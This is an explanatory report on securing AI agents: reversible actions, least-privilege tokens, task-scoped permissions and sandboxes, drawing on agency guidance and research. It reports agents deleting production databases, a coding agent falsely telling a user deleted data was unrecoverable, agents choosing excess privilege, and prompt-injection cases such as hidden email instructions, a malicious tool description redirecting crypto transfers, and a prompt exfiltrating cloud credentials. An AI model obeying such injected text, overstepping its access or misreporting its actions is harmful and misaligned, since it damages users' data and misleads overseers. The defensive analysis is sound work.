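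Many of these controls should transfer well, because they restrict actions regardless of motive. A rule that payments need a second approval applies whether the first request came from a thief, a careless clerk or an agent that misread an email. Agents are also easier to supervise than staff in some ways, because an employer can give an agent much narrower access than a person would put up with, and the harness can record every tool call.

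Other controls depend on things that agents lack. The prospect of losing their jobs or going to prison deters some employees. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer whom The Next Web quotes on the gym case, said that "only a legal person can be liable at law." The threat of punishment can still make the user or the developer more careful, but only if they can foresee what the agent might do. Mallah adds that an agent has no social presence, so colleagues have fewer chances to notice that something is wrong.

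Separation of duties also weakens if a second agent gives the approval. It works among people partly because a fraudster needs an accomplice and because two people seldom make the same mistake. Two copies of one model may well misread an instruction in the same way, without any collusion. Mallah therefore wants deterministic controls to come first, with AI supervisors only as a supplement. A person could also give the second approval, but this would take up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

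Perhaps the biggest difference between employees and agents is that agents may not follow unwritten rules about how to use their access. Companies can give staff fairly broad access because most people know they shouldn't work out a colleague's salary from the budget or delete a stranger's booking to see if it works. Access that was reasonable for an employee can therefore be too broad for an agent doing the same job, even if the agent has no hostile goal.

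## The case for keeping agents to low-risk, reversible tasks

An organisation can choose which jobs to give an agent even if nobody can write a rule for every harmful path it might take. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The directorate's ACSC wrote the guidance with the US agencies CISA and NSA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It also suggests asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

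### What the six agencies recommend

The agencies sort the risks into five categories:

- Privilege: an agent holds more access than its work requires, and anyone who hijacks it gains that access too.
- Design and configuration: for example, a system checks an agent's permissions once, at start-up, and keeps relying on the answer after it is out of date.
- Behaviour: an agent with the job of maximising a server's uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots.
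- Structure: agents that depend on one another pass errors along, as when one agent invents a fact and the next accepts it.
- Accountability: when several agents together approve a wrong payment, it is hard to work out which of them caused the error.

The six agencies regard AI systems as IT systems and want organisations to secure them within established cybersecurity frameworks, not as a separate discipline. Anyone who wants to extend existing security to agents would recognise their long list of controls. But the agencies add that these controls can support only a limited amount of work today, and they point to gaps in security tools, immature standards and, above all, weak testing. In their view, reliable validation is "nearly impossible" because current evaluations only partly capture real conditions and small changes in wording can alter the results.

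The case for keeping agents to low-risk, reversible tasks is reasonable. The expected damage from an agent depends on how often it fails and how much harm each failure does. Nobody can yet measure the failure rate well, particularly against a determined attacker, but an organisation can limit the harm by choosing which tasks the agent does.

The agencies recommend expanding an agent's access and autonomy in stages and reducing them after failures. The office assistant might start by drafting orders for its user to place, then place orders under $20 itself, and later orders up to $100. Until practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" over efficiency.

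The limit is probably best read as a starting point, though it isn't entirely clear how strict it is. The agencies don't define "low-risk", and they also recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took any. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave softer advice in July, encouraging organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and expand autonomy as assurance matures.

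Giving an agent a simple task also doesn't guarantee low risk, because the agent can do whatever its environment allows. Railway (2026), a cloud hosting company, described an AI agent that deleted a customer's live production database using a long-lived token it had found on a developer's machine. The token worked for the whole account, so a harmless assignment would have offered little protection. This is why the agencies limit access as well as tasks.

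### How to undo an agent's actions

Reversibility is useful because a mistake can be undone whatever caused it. Someone who backs up a budget spreadsheet needs to foresee that it might go wrong, but doesn't need to predict how.

A reversible action can still be high-risk. Restoring payroll records on Monday doesn't help staff who missed Friday's pay. Conversely, sending an email with a typo is irreversible but does little harm. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) therefore treats reversibility as a separate question from severity.

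A snapshot is a copy of files or data saved before the agent acted. Restoring it removes the agent's mistake but may also remove every change made since. Suppose the assistant adds a wrong row to the budget sheet at nine, Priya corrects another row at ten, and the user restores the snapshot at eleven. This undoes Priya's correction along with the assistant's mistake. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files, and restoring the whole file erased the later edit in all eight trials that had one. A merge, which compares the versions and removes only the agent's change, preserved the later edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to fix.

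Snapshots also have to be stored where the agent can't delete them. Railway warns in its documentation that wiping a volume (a unit of storage) deletes all of that volume's backups.

Soft deletion hides data for a set period before erasing it. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API, which the agent used, erased them immediately. The customer, PocketOS, got its data back, according to Tom's Hardware, and Railway has since given the API the same 48-hour window. Even that can be too short, because a volume deleted at six on Friday evening would be erased at six on Sunday, before staff return on Monday.

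With staged changes, the agent's work goes to a holding area and takes effect only when a person or another program releases it. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) describes a cleaning-service company whose agent updated records from employees' job-completion forms and might have overwritten good ones. A consultant added a second agent that puts new records in a temporary buffer, where an employee can reverse a mistake. An outbox that holds the office assistant's emails for ten minutes would work similarly.

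A compensating transaction is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund for a payment. The idea comes from databases. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes how a "saga" divides a long process into smaller transactions and pairs each with an operation that can undo its effects. If an assistant orders a lamp and then finds that it exceeds the budget, the saga cancels the order. Compensation may not undo everything, and the buyer may still owe a cancellation fee, for example.

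These methods can work together. *Planarian* (2026) describes a research system that takes snapshots of local files and processes and records compensating actions for changes elsewhere, with 3 per cent overhead. It can replay only the compensating actions that exist, though, and some of the office assistant's actions have none:

| The assistant's action | Can the company undo it? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
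| Adds a wrong row to the budget sheet | Yes, from a snapshot or version history | A full restore can erase colleagues' later edits |
| Deletes the user's email | Yes, if the server uses soft deletion | Someone must notice before the period ends |
| Orders the wrong lamp | Partly, by cancelling or returning it | The shop may charge a fee or refuse |
| Sends an email | No, once it has left the outbox | A correction doesn't make the recipient forget |
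| Reveals a password | No, but the company can change the password | An intruder may already have used it |
| Reveals a client's data | No | The company can't replace the client's data with new data |

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever made the change must have the authority to reverse it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. The gym-booking agent failed the second condition because it had no authority to restore the place it had cancelled.

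Resetting an agent is also different from undoing its actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the information an agent has accumulated, which an operator can always roll back to an earlier point, from the agent's changes to the outside world, which are only partly reversible. An administrator could restore last week's version of the hijacked office assistant in minutes, but the stranger would still have the invoices.

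### How common irreversible actions are

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol. They found that 203 of these change something, and labelled 115 of those irreversible. The labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with AI help, agreed with the draft rating on only 75, and rated most of the others less reversible than the draft had.

Actual use looks much safer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls by its customers' agents and classified only 0.8 per cent as irreversible. Both figures can be right, because an agent may have many irreversible tools but seldom call them. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where agents edit files repeatedly. A Claude model classified the calls, often without seeing their downstream effects.

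Even at a rate of 0.8 per cent, an agent that makes 250 calls a day would take two irreversible actions a day. These actions are often the point of the task. The office assistant may search, read and draft for dozens of steps before it sends the one email the user wanted.

### Whether undo works in practice

Many products have an undo function, but there is little public evidence that it works well. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) reviewed 38 harnesses and runtimes (the software that keeps agents running) and found at least documentation of an undo function for 34. For 15 of those, someone had publicly reported using it in real work, and only one of those reports described a full recovery. One user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved changes. In another product, Kilo Code, the revert function undid the main agent's edits but not those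 of its subagents.

Most of the reports in the study come from public bug trackers, where people write when something breaks and seldom when an undo works, so one in 15 is not a success rate. AI models also did the initial grading, which Hapuarachchi then checked alone. None of the 38 products could compensate for what an agent had done in an outside system. This finding is less exposed to the reporting bias because it concerns what the products offer. Researchers had evaluated such compensation in three systems, but Hapuarachchi found no report of anyone running them in live use.

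Research on agents with lasting memory has the same gap. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found any rollback mechanism in just 27 of 435 works, and fewer still covered reversing effects outside the agent.

Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) reports that 30 per cent of companies have robust, fully tested rollback, and 43 per cent say their recovery processes don't cover all agents or incident types. The survey reached 804 decision-makers at large firms that run agents. Its sponsor, Rubrik, sells rollback software and so benefits if companies look unprepared, but executives may also overrate how prepared they are.

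An organisation can now use snapshots, staging and soft deletion for data it controls, provided it tests them in its own installation. General methods for offsetting the effects of agents' actions in outside systems are still early-stage. Staff shouldn't rely on the agent to tell them what can be recovered. When a Replit coding agent deleted a company's database in July 2025, it told the user that the data couldn't be restored. Replit restored it from checkpoints, IT Brew reports.

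*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that when the reversible parts of a job become very easy to undo, people and agents treat the irreversible parts differently. A user who has reversed twenty bad edits with one click may well look less carefully at the email that follows. This worry is plausible, but so far it rests on argument rather than measurement.

### What restricting agents costs

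Anthropic told NIST that overly restrictive deployment would sacrifice economic benefits, and that a person who had to approve every action might as well do the task themselves. It reported that its own staff were roughly two to three times as productive as a year earlier. Anthropic sells agents, so that figure deserves some caution, but the general point is hard to dispute, because users have to finish most jobs themselves if an assistant can't send, buy or delete anything.

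Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs from two agent benchmarks and counted where a rule based on reversibility would have paused for approval. Of 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a pause. This is a rough guide to how often such a rule would interrupt users, because the runs all came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and benchmark tasks may involve more consequential actions than everyday work does.

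Anthropic also argues that developers learn to secure agents by releasing them under constraints. It first gave Claude in Chrome, an agent that browses the web, to about a thousand subscribers, and used what it learned to build safeguards before offering the product to all paying users. The agencies' gradual deployment is similar, but it would limit what the agent may do rather than how many people can use it. A small release protects the public from a widespread failure but does less for the thousand people in the trial, whose agents are reading hostile web pages from the first day.

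Many companies had already taken a position similar to the agencies'. In a survey of 603 business and technology leaders reported by Fortune (2025), 43 per cent trusted agents only with limited or routine operational tasks.

Low-risk work can still be substantial. The office assistant could prepare an entire budget in a copy of the spreadsheet, and a person could check it before it replaced the original. Staging changes this way keeps much of the agent's value when checking is quicker than doing the work. It helps less when checking takes as long as the work or when the agent has to respond within seconds.

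### When to allow riskier work

The six agencies want continuous evaluation to determine when to expand an agent's scope, but they set no threshold. Users' familiarity with an agent is a poor basis for that decision. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they were probably still paying attention, but their greater trust doesn't show that the agent had become safer.

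If the company wants the office assistant to email suppliers without review, it first needs a count of the errors the assistant makes on the same task under supervision. If the user has checked 300 drafts and found no serious mistakes, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level (with no failures in *n* trials, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*). That rate may be acceptable for toner orders but not for contracts.

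A clean record is also weak evidence that an agent can withstand attacks, because attackers have no reason to target one that can't reach anything valuable. Anthropic expects attacks to increase as agents gain more access. The company deploying the assistant therefore needs to test the whole installation with adaptive attacks, using the permissions the assistant will have after the change.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing rollback procedures and identifying irreversible effects in advance so that stricter controls can apply to them. A team could rehearse recovery by planting a mistake, letting colleagues keep working, and then measuring how long the mistake goes unnoticed and whether the repair preserves their work.

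For actions that remain irreversible, the company has to decide how large a loss it could bear and enforce that limit outside the model. A spending cap does this for purchases. No similar limit exists for confidential data, because one email can disclose a whole client file, so the assistant should probably be allowed to send email freely only where it can't read such files.

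## Least privilege: how narrowly an agent's permissions can be cut

Keeping client files away from an assistant that can send email is an example of least privilege. Applying the principle more generally requires working out what access the assistant needs, which can change with every request. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to do this when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment. They were writing for the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercial products.

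### From request to revocation

If the company wants the office assistant to have exactly the access it needs to order Priya's lamp, the process has six steps:

1. The company registers the assistant as an identity of its own, separate from its user. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend a trusted registry of agents, and want systems to refuse any agent or key that isn't in it.
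2. The harness authenticates, which means it proves that it holds the secret key belonging to that identity.
3. Someone or something derives the permissions from the task. The lamp order needs three: search the user's mail, place an order and edit the budget sheet.
4. An authorisation server issues credentials that cover those three permissions and expire after 15 minutes.
5. The mail server, the file server and the purchasing system check the credentials on every call.
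6. When the order is complete, the authorisation server revokes the credentials without waiting for them to expire.

Ordinary software can handle all of this except deriving the permissions, which takes some understanding of the request. The basic standards also exist. SPIFFE gives each running program a cryptographic identity, and OAuth 2.0 covers issuing and presenting tokens. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, organisations can already issue tightly scoped tokens that only the intended service will accept.

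Many agents hold a long-lived API key. NIST points out that such a key gives broad access and doesn't prove who is using it, and that people often leave keys in configuration files and logs. A short-lived token gives a thief less time to use it. The OAuth extension Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession also ties the token to a private key, so a copy of the token is useless without that key.

Checking an agent's permissions on every call guards against outdated authorization decisions. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker compromises a customer-support agent's scheduling component. Permissions left over from start-up then let the attacker use sensitive account functions, and from there reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. Revocation can also take effect late, because many tokens contain a signed list of permissions that a server can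 accept without contacting the issuer. If such a token has a 15-minute lifetime, it allows at most 15 minutes of extra access after it is revoked.

### Acting on a user's behalf

The quickest way to give an assistant access is to hand over its user's login. The mail server then can't tell the two apart, and the assistant can do everything its user can. On-behalf-of delegation replaces the shared login with a token that identifies both the user and the agent. For the lamp order, it might contain the following:

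| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| User | The employee who asked for the lamp |
| Agent | The office assistant |
| Accepted by | The company's purchasing system only |
| Permitted action | One order of up to $100 |
| Expires | 15 minutes after issue |

The purchasing system can check that both the employee and the assistant are allowed to buy supplies before it accepts the order. *Security leaders*, an undated web page about agent identity, describes a draft OAuth extension that records delegation in the token's "act" field. Another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can express details, such as the spending limit, that traditional OAuth permissions are too coarse to express.

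Checking the user's permissions as well would stop an attack that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe. A company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. If the token also identified the insider, the server could refuse the deletion because the insider has no right to delete logs.

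The same check wouldn't stop the stranger's hidden instruction to the office assistant, because the token correctly identifies a user who is allowed to forward the invoices. Both cases involve a confused deputy, but identifying the user helps only when the bad instruction comes from that user.

Delegation gets harder when one agent passes work to another. If the assistant hands the price comparison to a second agent, that agent's token should allow it only to read shop pages, not to place orders. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification meant to carry authority along such a chain while narrowing it at each step. The six agencies also say agents shouldn't start unapproved delegations without an expiry time and a record of who granted what. Official worked examples may take a while, since NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project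 that Booth and colleagues outlined as soliciting comments.

### The hijacked procurement agent

The fullest example of a confused deputy from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is the procurement agent whose logs looked legitimate after an attack. In their example, a company lets the agent approve purchases and deal with vendors. To reduce friction, the company gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories, and evaluates those permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs.

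An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and can now exploit the agent's access, which is far broader than the tool needs. The attacker uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user couldn't do, and no alert goes off at any point.

If the tool only looks up delivery dates, an agent under least privilege would handle a delivery query with a credential that can only read orders, so the contract repository would reject an attempt to change a contract. For high-impact actions such as payments, the agencies recommend just-in-time credentials, which a system issues only when the agent needs them, and a fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged call. The company could go further and issue each payment credential for one supplier, one invoice and one amount.

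These measures would greatly limit the attack, but part of it could still work. The agent has to approve real payments, and an attacker who controls the information about a payment may be able to make the agent approve a false invoice, even if its credential is as narrow as possible. The cryptographic proof doesn't prevent this, because the request really does come from the agent. The company would need to check the invoice against sources such as the purchase order and a delivery record.

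### Twelve permissions for a day, or three for fifteen minutes

In a hypothetical case, the office assistant holds 12 standing permissions, and the lamp order needs 3 of them for 15 minutes. Somebody hijacks the assistant, and the company takes 24 hours to notice. Multiplying permissions by hours gives a crude measure of what the hijacker could use.

| | Standing permissions | Task-scoped permissions |
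|---|---|---|
| Permissions available | 12 | 3 |
| Time available | 24 hours | 0.25 hours |
| Permission-hours | 12 × 24 = 288 | 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 |

The standing permissions expose 384 times as much as a 15-minute credential if the assistant does one task a day. If it does 20 similar tasks, each with its own 15-minute credential, the credentials total 15 permission-hours a day and the ratio falls to about 19.

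The time limit helps most when someone steals a credential and tries to use it later. It helps much less against prompt injection, because the hidden instruction takes effect while the assistant's credentials are still valid, and forwarding a folder of invoices takes seconds. Most of the protection against prompt injection comes from giving the assistant 3 permissions instead of 12. The stranger's instruction to forward the invoices would fail because the assistant doesn't need permission to send mail to order a lamp, so it wouldn't have it. But an instruction to ship a $95 lamp to the stranger's house might succeed, because the task requires permission to place an order.

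### Fixed permissions for tool servers

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) tested limits that depend mainly on the tool. It studied MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Many of these servers run on the user's computer with all the user's privileges, so a server that looks up weather forecasts could also read private files.

The system borrows from Android, where each app declares the permissions it needs. Every server gets a manifest, a short file listing capabilities such as reading files or connecting to the network. The user approves the specifics, such as one folder or one web address, and a container (a kind of sandbox) blocks everything else. The servers need no changes.

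Writing manifests by hand takes time, so the researchers had language models draft them from the source code of 296 popular servers. They sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 74 per cent never answered. The published percentages imply that 17 developers accepted the manifest, 4 rejected it and 4 were still discussing it. The reported accuracy of 80.9 per cent is therefore based on only 21 developers, the 17 who accepted and the 4 who rejected.

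Two of the researchers also wrote manifests for 48 servers and compared them with the generated ones. The two versions agreed on 787 of 816 capabilities, or 96.4 per cent. This rate is less impressive than it looks, because most servers need only a few capabilities and each one that both versions leave out counts as an agreement. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the generated manifest lacked a capability that the researchers had included, which would tend to break a server's functions rather than expose its user. However, the developers who replied reported no missing capabilities, so some may not have checked closely.

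Bühler and colleagues first tested the system's security with a server they built to steal a private login key. Without restrictions, the server succeeded. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it, and under the full policy it couldn't read the key either. They then ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. The system stopped the attacks that tried to go beyond the manifest, including one by a maps server that secretly switched to an attacker's web address. The protection added less than a millisecond to each operation and a few hundred milliseconds at start-up.

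Other attacks succeeded because they used only permissions the manifest granted. In one, the description of a server for telling the time told the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to a particular address. A different server, which was allowed to make transfers, carried them out. An SQL injection attack also worked against a server that needed access to its database.

In these security tests, the researchers wrote or checked the manifests by hand and used attacks that were fixed in advance. The results are therefore good evidence of what a correct manifest can stop, but weaker evidence about automatically generated manifests or attackers who adapt.

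### Permissions for each task

Companies usually set employees' access by role. Everyone in finance gets the finance permissions, whatever they are working on that day, because changing access for every task would take too much administrative work. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that agents don't need this compromise. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and predict the necessary permissions almost immediately.

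Noyan's system grants an agent a permission only if three layers all allow it. A role ceiling sets the maximum permissions for any agent in a department. A small language model, fine-tuned as a classifier, reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs. A set of prohibitions then removes dangerous combinations of permissions.

The dataset has 600 task descriptions, generated by a language model, for a fictional company with six departments. Each task is labeled with the smallest set of permissions it needs, out of 15. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. Each high-risk permission adds three points of exposure, each medium-risk permission adds two and each low-risk permission adds one, so an agent with all 15 has 31 points.

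| Arrangement | Exposure removed | Tasks denied a permission they need |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 permissions for every task | 0% | 0% |
| Role ceiling alone | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier alone | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three layers | 84.4% | 23% |

The headline figure of 84.4 per cent compares the system with giving every agent every permission. A company that already uses roles would start with less exposure, and the classifier removed 78.3 per cent of what remained. The measure also counts wrong refusals as improvements, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 per cent. The extra 0.2 points from adding the role ceiling came entirely from two tasks that lost a permission they needed.

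With the classifier alone, about 4.9 points of exposure remained on an average task. Only about 0.5 of those points were unnecessary, and the rest came from permissions the task needed. Even a perfect classifier could therefore reduce exposure only slightly further, and a hijacker could still misuse the permissions the task required.

The main drawback of narrow permissions is that some tasks can't finish without extra access. Before running the experiments, Noyan set a standard for realistic use: fewer than 10 per cent of tasks should lack a permission they need, and precision (roughly, the share of granted permissions that were correct) should be at least 90 per cent. No configuration met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given only six examples, denied a necessary permission on 11 per cent of tasks and granted an unnecessary one on 42 per cent. At the same settings,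 the fine-tuned classifier's figures were 21 and 23 per cent.

These rates are imprecise because they come from only 100 test tasks. The 23 per cent in the table is compatible with a true rate from about 16 to 32 per cent. The training and test data also cover the same six departments, so the classifier might do worse in an unfamiliar one.

The evaluation didn't test attacks, because every task in the dataset is legitimate. The classifier does read the task before the agent opens any email, so instructions hidden in an email come too late to widen the agent's permissions. But if the task itself arrives in an email or a support ticket, an attacker could influence its description, and Noyan expects the classifier would then grant too many permissions.

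### When nobody knows what the task needs

It is easy to decide which permissions an agent needs for "Order the lamp", but "Get the new office ready by March" might involve suppliers, contracts, staff records and the building's alarm system, and nobody knows which until the work is under way. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with skills, the written instructions that extend agents such as OpenClaw. A skill describes how to reach a goal, but the model chooses the tools at runtime. The same skill can produce different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text, so an administrator can't work out the necessary permissions from the skill alone.

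The company could start the agent with narrow permissions and let it request more. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) describes Progent, a research system in which a model writes the policy and any expansion requires approval. However, each request interrupts somebody, and NIST warns that people who get too many will start clicking "allow" by reflex. The company could also split the office move into smaller jobs with separate permissions, but someone would have to do that work.

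If a model writes the policy, part of the guarantee remains because ordinary software still enforces it. But the policy may be wrong from the start, and an attacker may be able to mislead the model. *SkillScope* (2026) argues that some use of a model is necessary, because static rules alone can't judge whether an action is excessive for a particular task. In its design, the model must base that judgement on supplied evidence, and fixed constraints then enforce the result.

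*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes IntentCap, a system in which a model writes short-lived grants of permission and a deterministic checker validates them before any action takes effect. The system also gives a user's explicit request more authority than text from a document to choose a destination or widen access. This addresses the case of the stranger's email fairly directly. It is less clear how a checker could catch a grant that breaks no rule but is broader than the user's request called for, since recognising that takes the same understanding of the task as writing the grant.

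A company could instead give the agent several tools and rely on it to pick the least powerful one that can do the task. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tests this choice in eleven models. The weaker tool can complete every task, so any use of the stronger one reflects the model's preference. *FORTIS* (2026) reports that in ordinary use, with no attacker involved, models from several families chose more privilege than they needed.

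Training agents to use least privilege seems to help. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), a trained agent behaved safely in all 1,020 test runs on kinds of task it hadn't seen in training. The untrained version, given the same instruction to use least privilege, behaved safely in 689. The result comes from the most stable of three training runs, and the researchers suspected that their tasks lacked variety. Even a model with a perfect record might behave unsafely under attack, so training is better used to supplement limits outside the model than to replace them.

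### Dangerous pairs and harmful arguments

Some permissions are fairly safe alone but dangerous together. An agent that can read the customer database but can't contact outsiders has no direct way to leak the data to them. Permission to send external email gives it one. One of the three prohibitions in Noyan's system bars any agent that can read the database from sending external email, except in four departments whose work involves both.

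When the classifier was working, the prohibitions never removed any permissions, because the classifier hadn't granted any of the forbidden pairs. Noyan then removed the classifier to simulate an attacker bypassing it. The prohibitions reduced the exposure of three departments' agents by 11.5 to 13.6 per cent but blocked 6 to 31 per cent of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would never have used both permissions in the pair. It might be better to block one permission only after the agent has used the other, which Noyan proposes but hasn't tested.

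A single permission can also be dangerous if the agent supplies a harmful argument, meaning a value such as a recipient or an amount, as in the redirected cryptocurrency transfer. Rich Authorization Requests could limit a payment credential to one recipient and a maximum amount, and the purchasing system could accept only the office's address for the lamp. Noyan similarly simulated a fixed list of approved recipients for external email. It was the only change in the study that improved both measures, raising precision from 91.5 to 94 per cent and reducing the share of tasks denied a necessary permission from 21 to 18 per cent.

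More specific permissions would also help. Permission to read the database accounted for 34 per cent of the remaining unnecessary exposure, weighted by risk. That one permission covered both harmless and sensitive data, so no classifier could grant access to one without the other. Noyan concludes that splitting such permissions by sensitivity is now more useful than improving the classifier.

Lists of acceptable values work only if someone knows the values in advance. An administrator can list the company's suppliers, but not every acceptable sentence in an email to them. If the assistant has to read a client's plans and write to a supplier about them, a permission can limit who receives the message but can't reliably limit what the message reveals.

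### How ready the two kinds of scoping are

Static scoping, where a person chooses a fixed, narrow set of permissions, is much more mature than automatic task scoping, where software derives a new set from each request.

| Test | Static scoping | Automatic task scoping |
|---|---|---|
| Working implementations exist | Yes, including access-control services from cloud providers | Partly: Noyan published code and a trained model, but they cover a fictional company's 15 permissions |
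| A standard or shared format exists | Yes for identities and tokens, but standards for chains of agents are still developing | OAuth extensions can express the resulting permissions but don't specify how to derive them |
| In use in live systems | Yes, though many agents still have broad, long-lived keys | Noyan's evidence comes only from synthetic tasks |
| Measured against adaptive attackers | Less important for the token itself, but each installation needs testing | No: Noyan tested no attacks |

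Static scoping can be deployed now. By design, it prevents a hijacked agent from using access it doesn't have, as long as the agent can't alter or avoid the check. That condition often fails. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used OpenClaw-style agents and found that several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. All four agents controlled file access at the same privilege level at which they processed input, so the check wasn't isolated from the agent it was meant to restrict. Checks at the mail server or a separate gateway are safer.

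*Compromise Is Not Consequence* tests such checks by replaying agents' decisions under four sets of permissions. It records separately whether an attack misled the model and whether anything changed as a result. A company could test its own agent this way by replaying the decision to forward the invoices under the old and new permissions. The researchers wrote the permissions themselves, so the method tests whether permissions are enforced but not whether a system can work out which ones a task needs.

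Automatic task scoping is still early-stage as a way to block actions, but it may already be useful for advising administrators. Noyan describes an observe-only mode that logs a disputed permission without blocking the task. An administrator could use those logs to find standing permissions that an agent never seems to need and remove them by hand.

For recurring tasks, a template can replace the classifier. Someone at the company can write one for ordering supplies, with the three permissions and the 15-minute limit, and the user can select it from a menu before typing the request. The permissions are then specific to the task, and the stranger can't influence which ones are chosen, because the choice doesn't depend on a model or an email.

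## Isolation: confining what an agent's code can reach

A template with three permissions limits the office assistant only when it acts through servers that check permissions. If the assistant can also write and run scripts, a script could bypass those servers, reading any file on the computer and opening its own network connections. A sandbox addresses this by restricting what the script itself can reach.

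### What a sandbox limits

For a script that tidies the budget sheet, a sandbox can limit four things:

- Files: the script can open the budget folder but not the rest of the disk.
- Network: it can connect to a few approved addresses, or to nothing.
- Processes: it can start only certain programs, and can't interfere with others or leave one running afterwards.
- Secrets: keys and passwords stay out of the files and settings the script can read.

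The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces most of these limits, whatever the model intended.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why an agent needs both file and network limits. Without a network limit, a hijacked agent could send out sensitive files, such as login keys. Without a file limit, it could escape the sandbox and get network access, for example by altering a file that a program outside the sandbox later runs.

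Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives sandboxed commands no direct internet connection. According to Anthropic, they can only contact a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that connects to approved domains and asks the user about new ones. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox also reduced permission requests by 84 per cent, which can make the agent less tiresome to use.

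### Restrictions, containers and virtual machines

The main ways to build a sandbox differ in how much the agent's code shares with the host, the computer it runs on.

| Method | What the code shares with the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | The kernel, and all files the rules don't block | Almost no delay, but the rules must cover every sensitive file |
| Container | The kernel, but not the file system | A short start-up, and a kernel flaw could expose other containers |
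| Virtual machine | The hardware, and any folders the user connects | A full boot, more engineering and less visibility for security tools |

Anthropic isolates code differently in three of its products. Its chat service runs code in containers with gVisor, which adds a layer between the container and the kernel. Claude Code relies on operating-system restrictions, partly because its users are mostly developers who can judge an unusual command. Claude Cowork is for office workers, most of whom can't, so it runs code in a virtual machine.

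Cognition's *What We Learned Building Cloud Agents* (2026) argues that companies running many agents in the cloud should use virtual machines. Containers on one computer share a kernel, so an agent that breaks through it could reach other sessions' files and credentials. Agents also generate their own code and probe their surroundings in unpredictable ways, which makes such an escape more plausible. Cognition also favors virtual machines because a coding agent may wait hours for a reviewer, and a virtual machine can save its full state, shut down and resume later.

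Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and would like companies to buy its infrastructure instead of building their own. Its claim that one compromised session can access every other container overstates the danger, since the session would first need a kernel flaw or a bad configuration. The argument is strongest when strangers' agents share a computer, and matters less for one person's assistant on one laptop. Cognition says its own small virtual machines took over a year of engineering, but a company can now rent or download similar technology, such as Firecracker, which AWS uses.

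Virtual machines also cause trouble after installation. Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside one, so the product was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Corporate security software also couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so administrators now have to retrieve event logs afterwards instead of monitoring it live.

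### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. The prompt's set-up steps included an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences that look for departures from the user's wishes could not have detected the attack, because the user had typed the request. A sandbox that kept the credentials out of Claude's reach would have stopped the attack.

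The agent may still need to use a credential, and a proxy can let it do so without seeing the credential. If the office assistant orders a lamp, its request leaves the sandbox without the shop's key. The proxy identifies the session, checks the request, adds the key, forwards the order and returns the shop's reply. A hijacked assistant could not find the key by searching the files in its sandbox.

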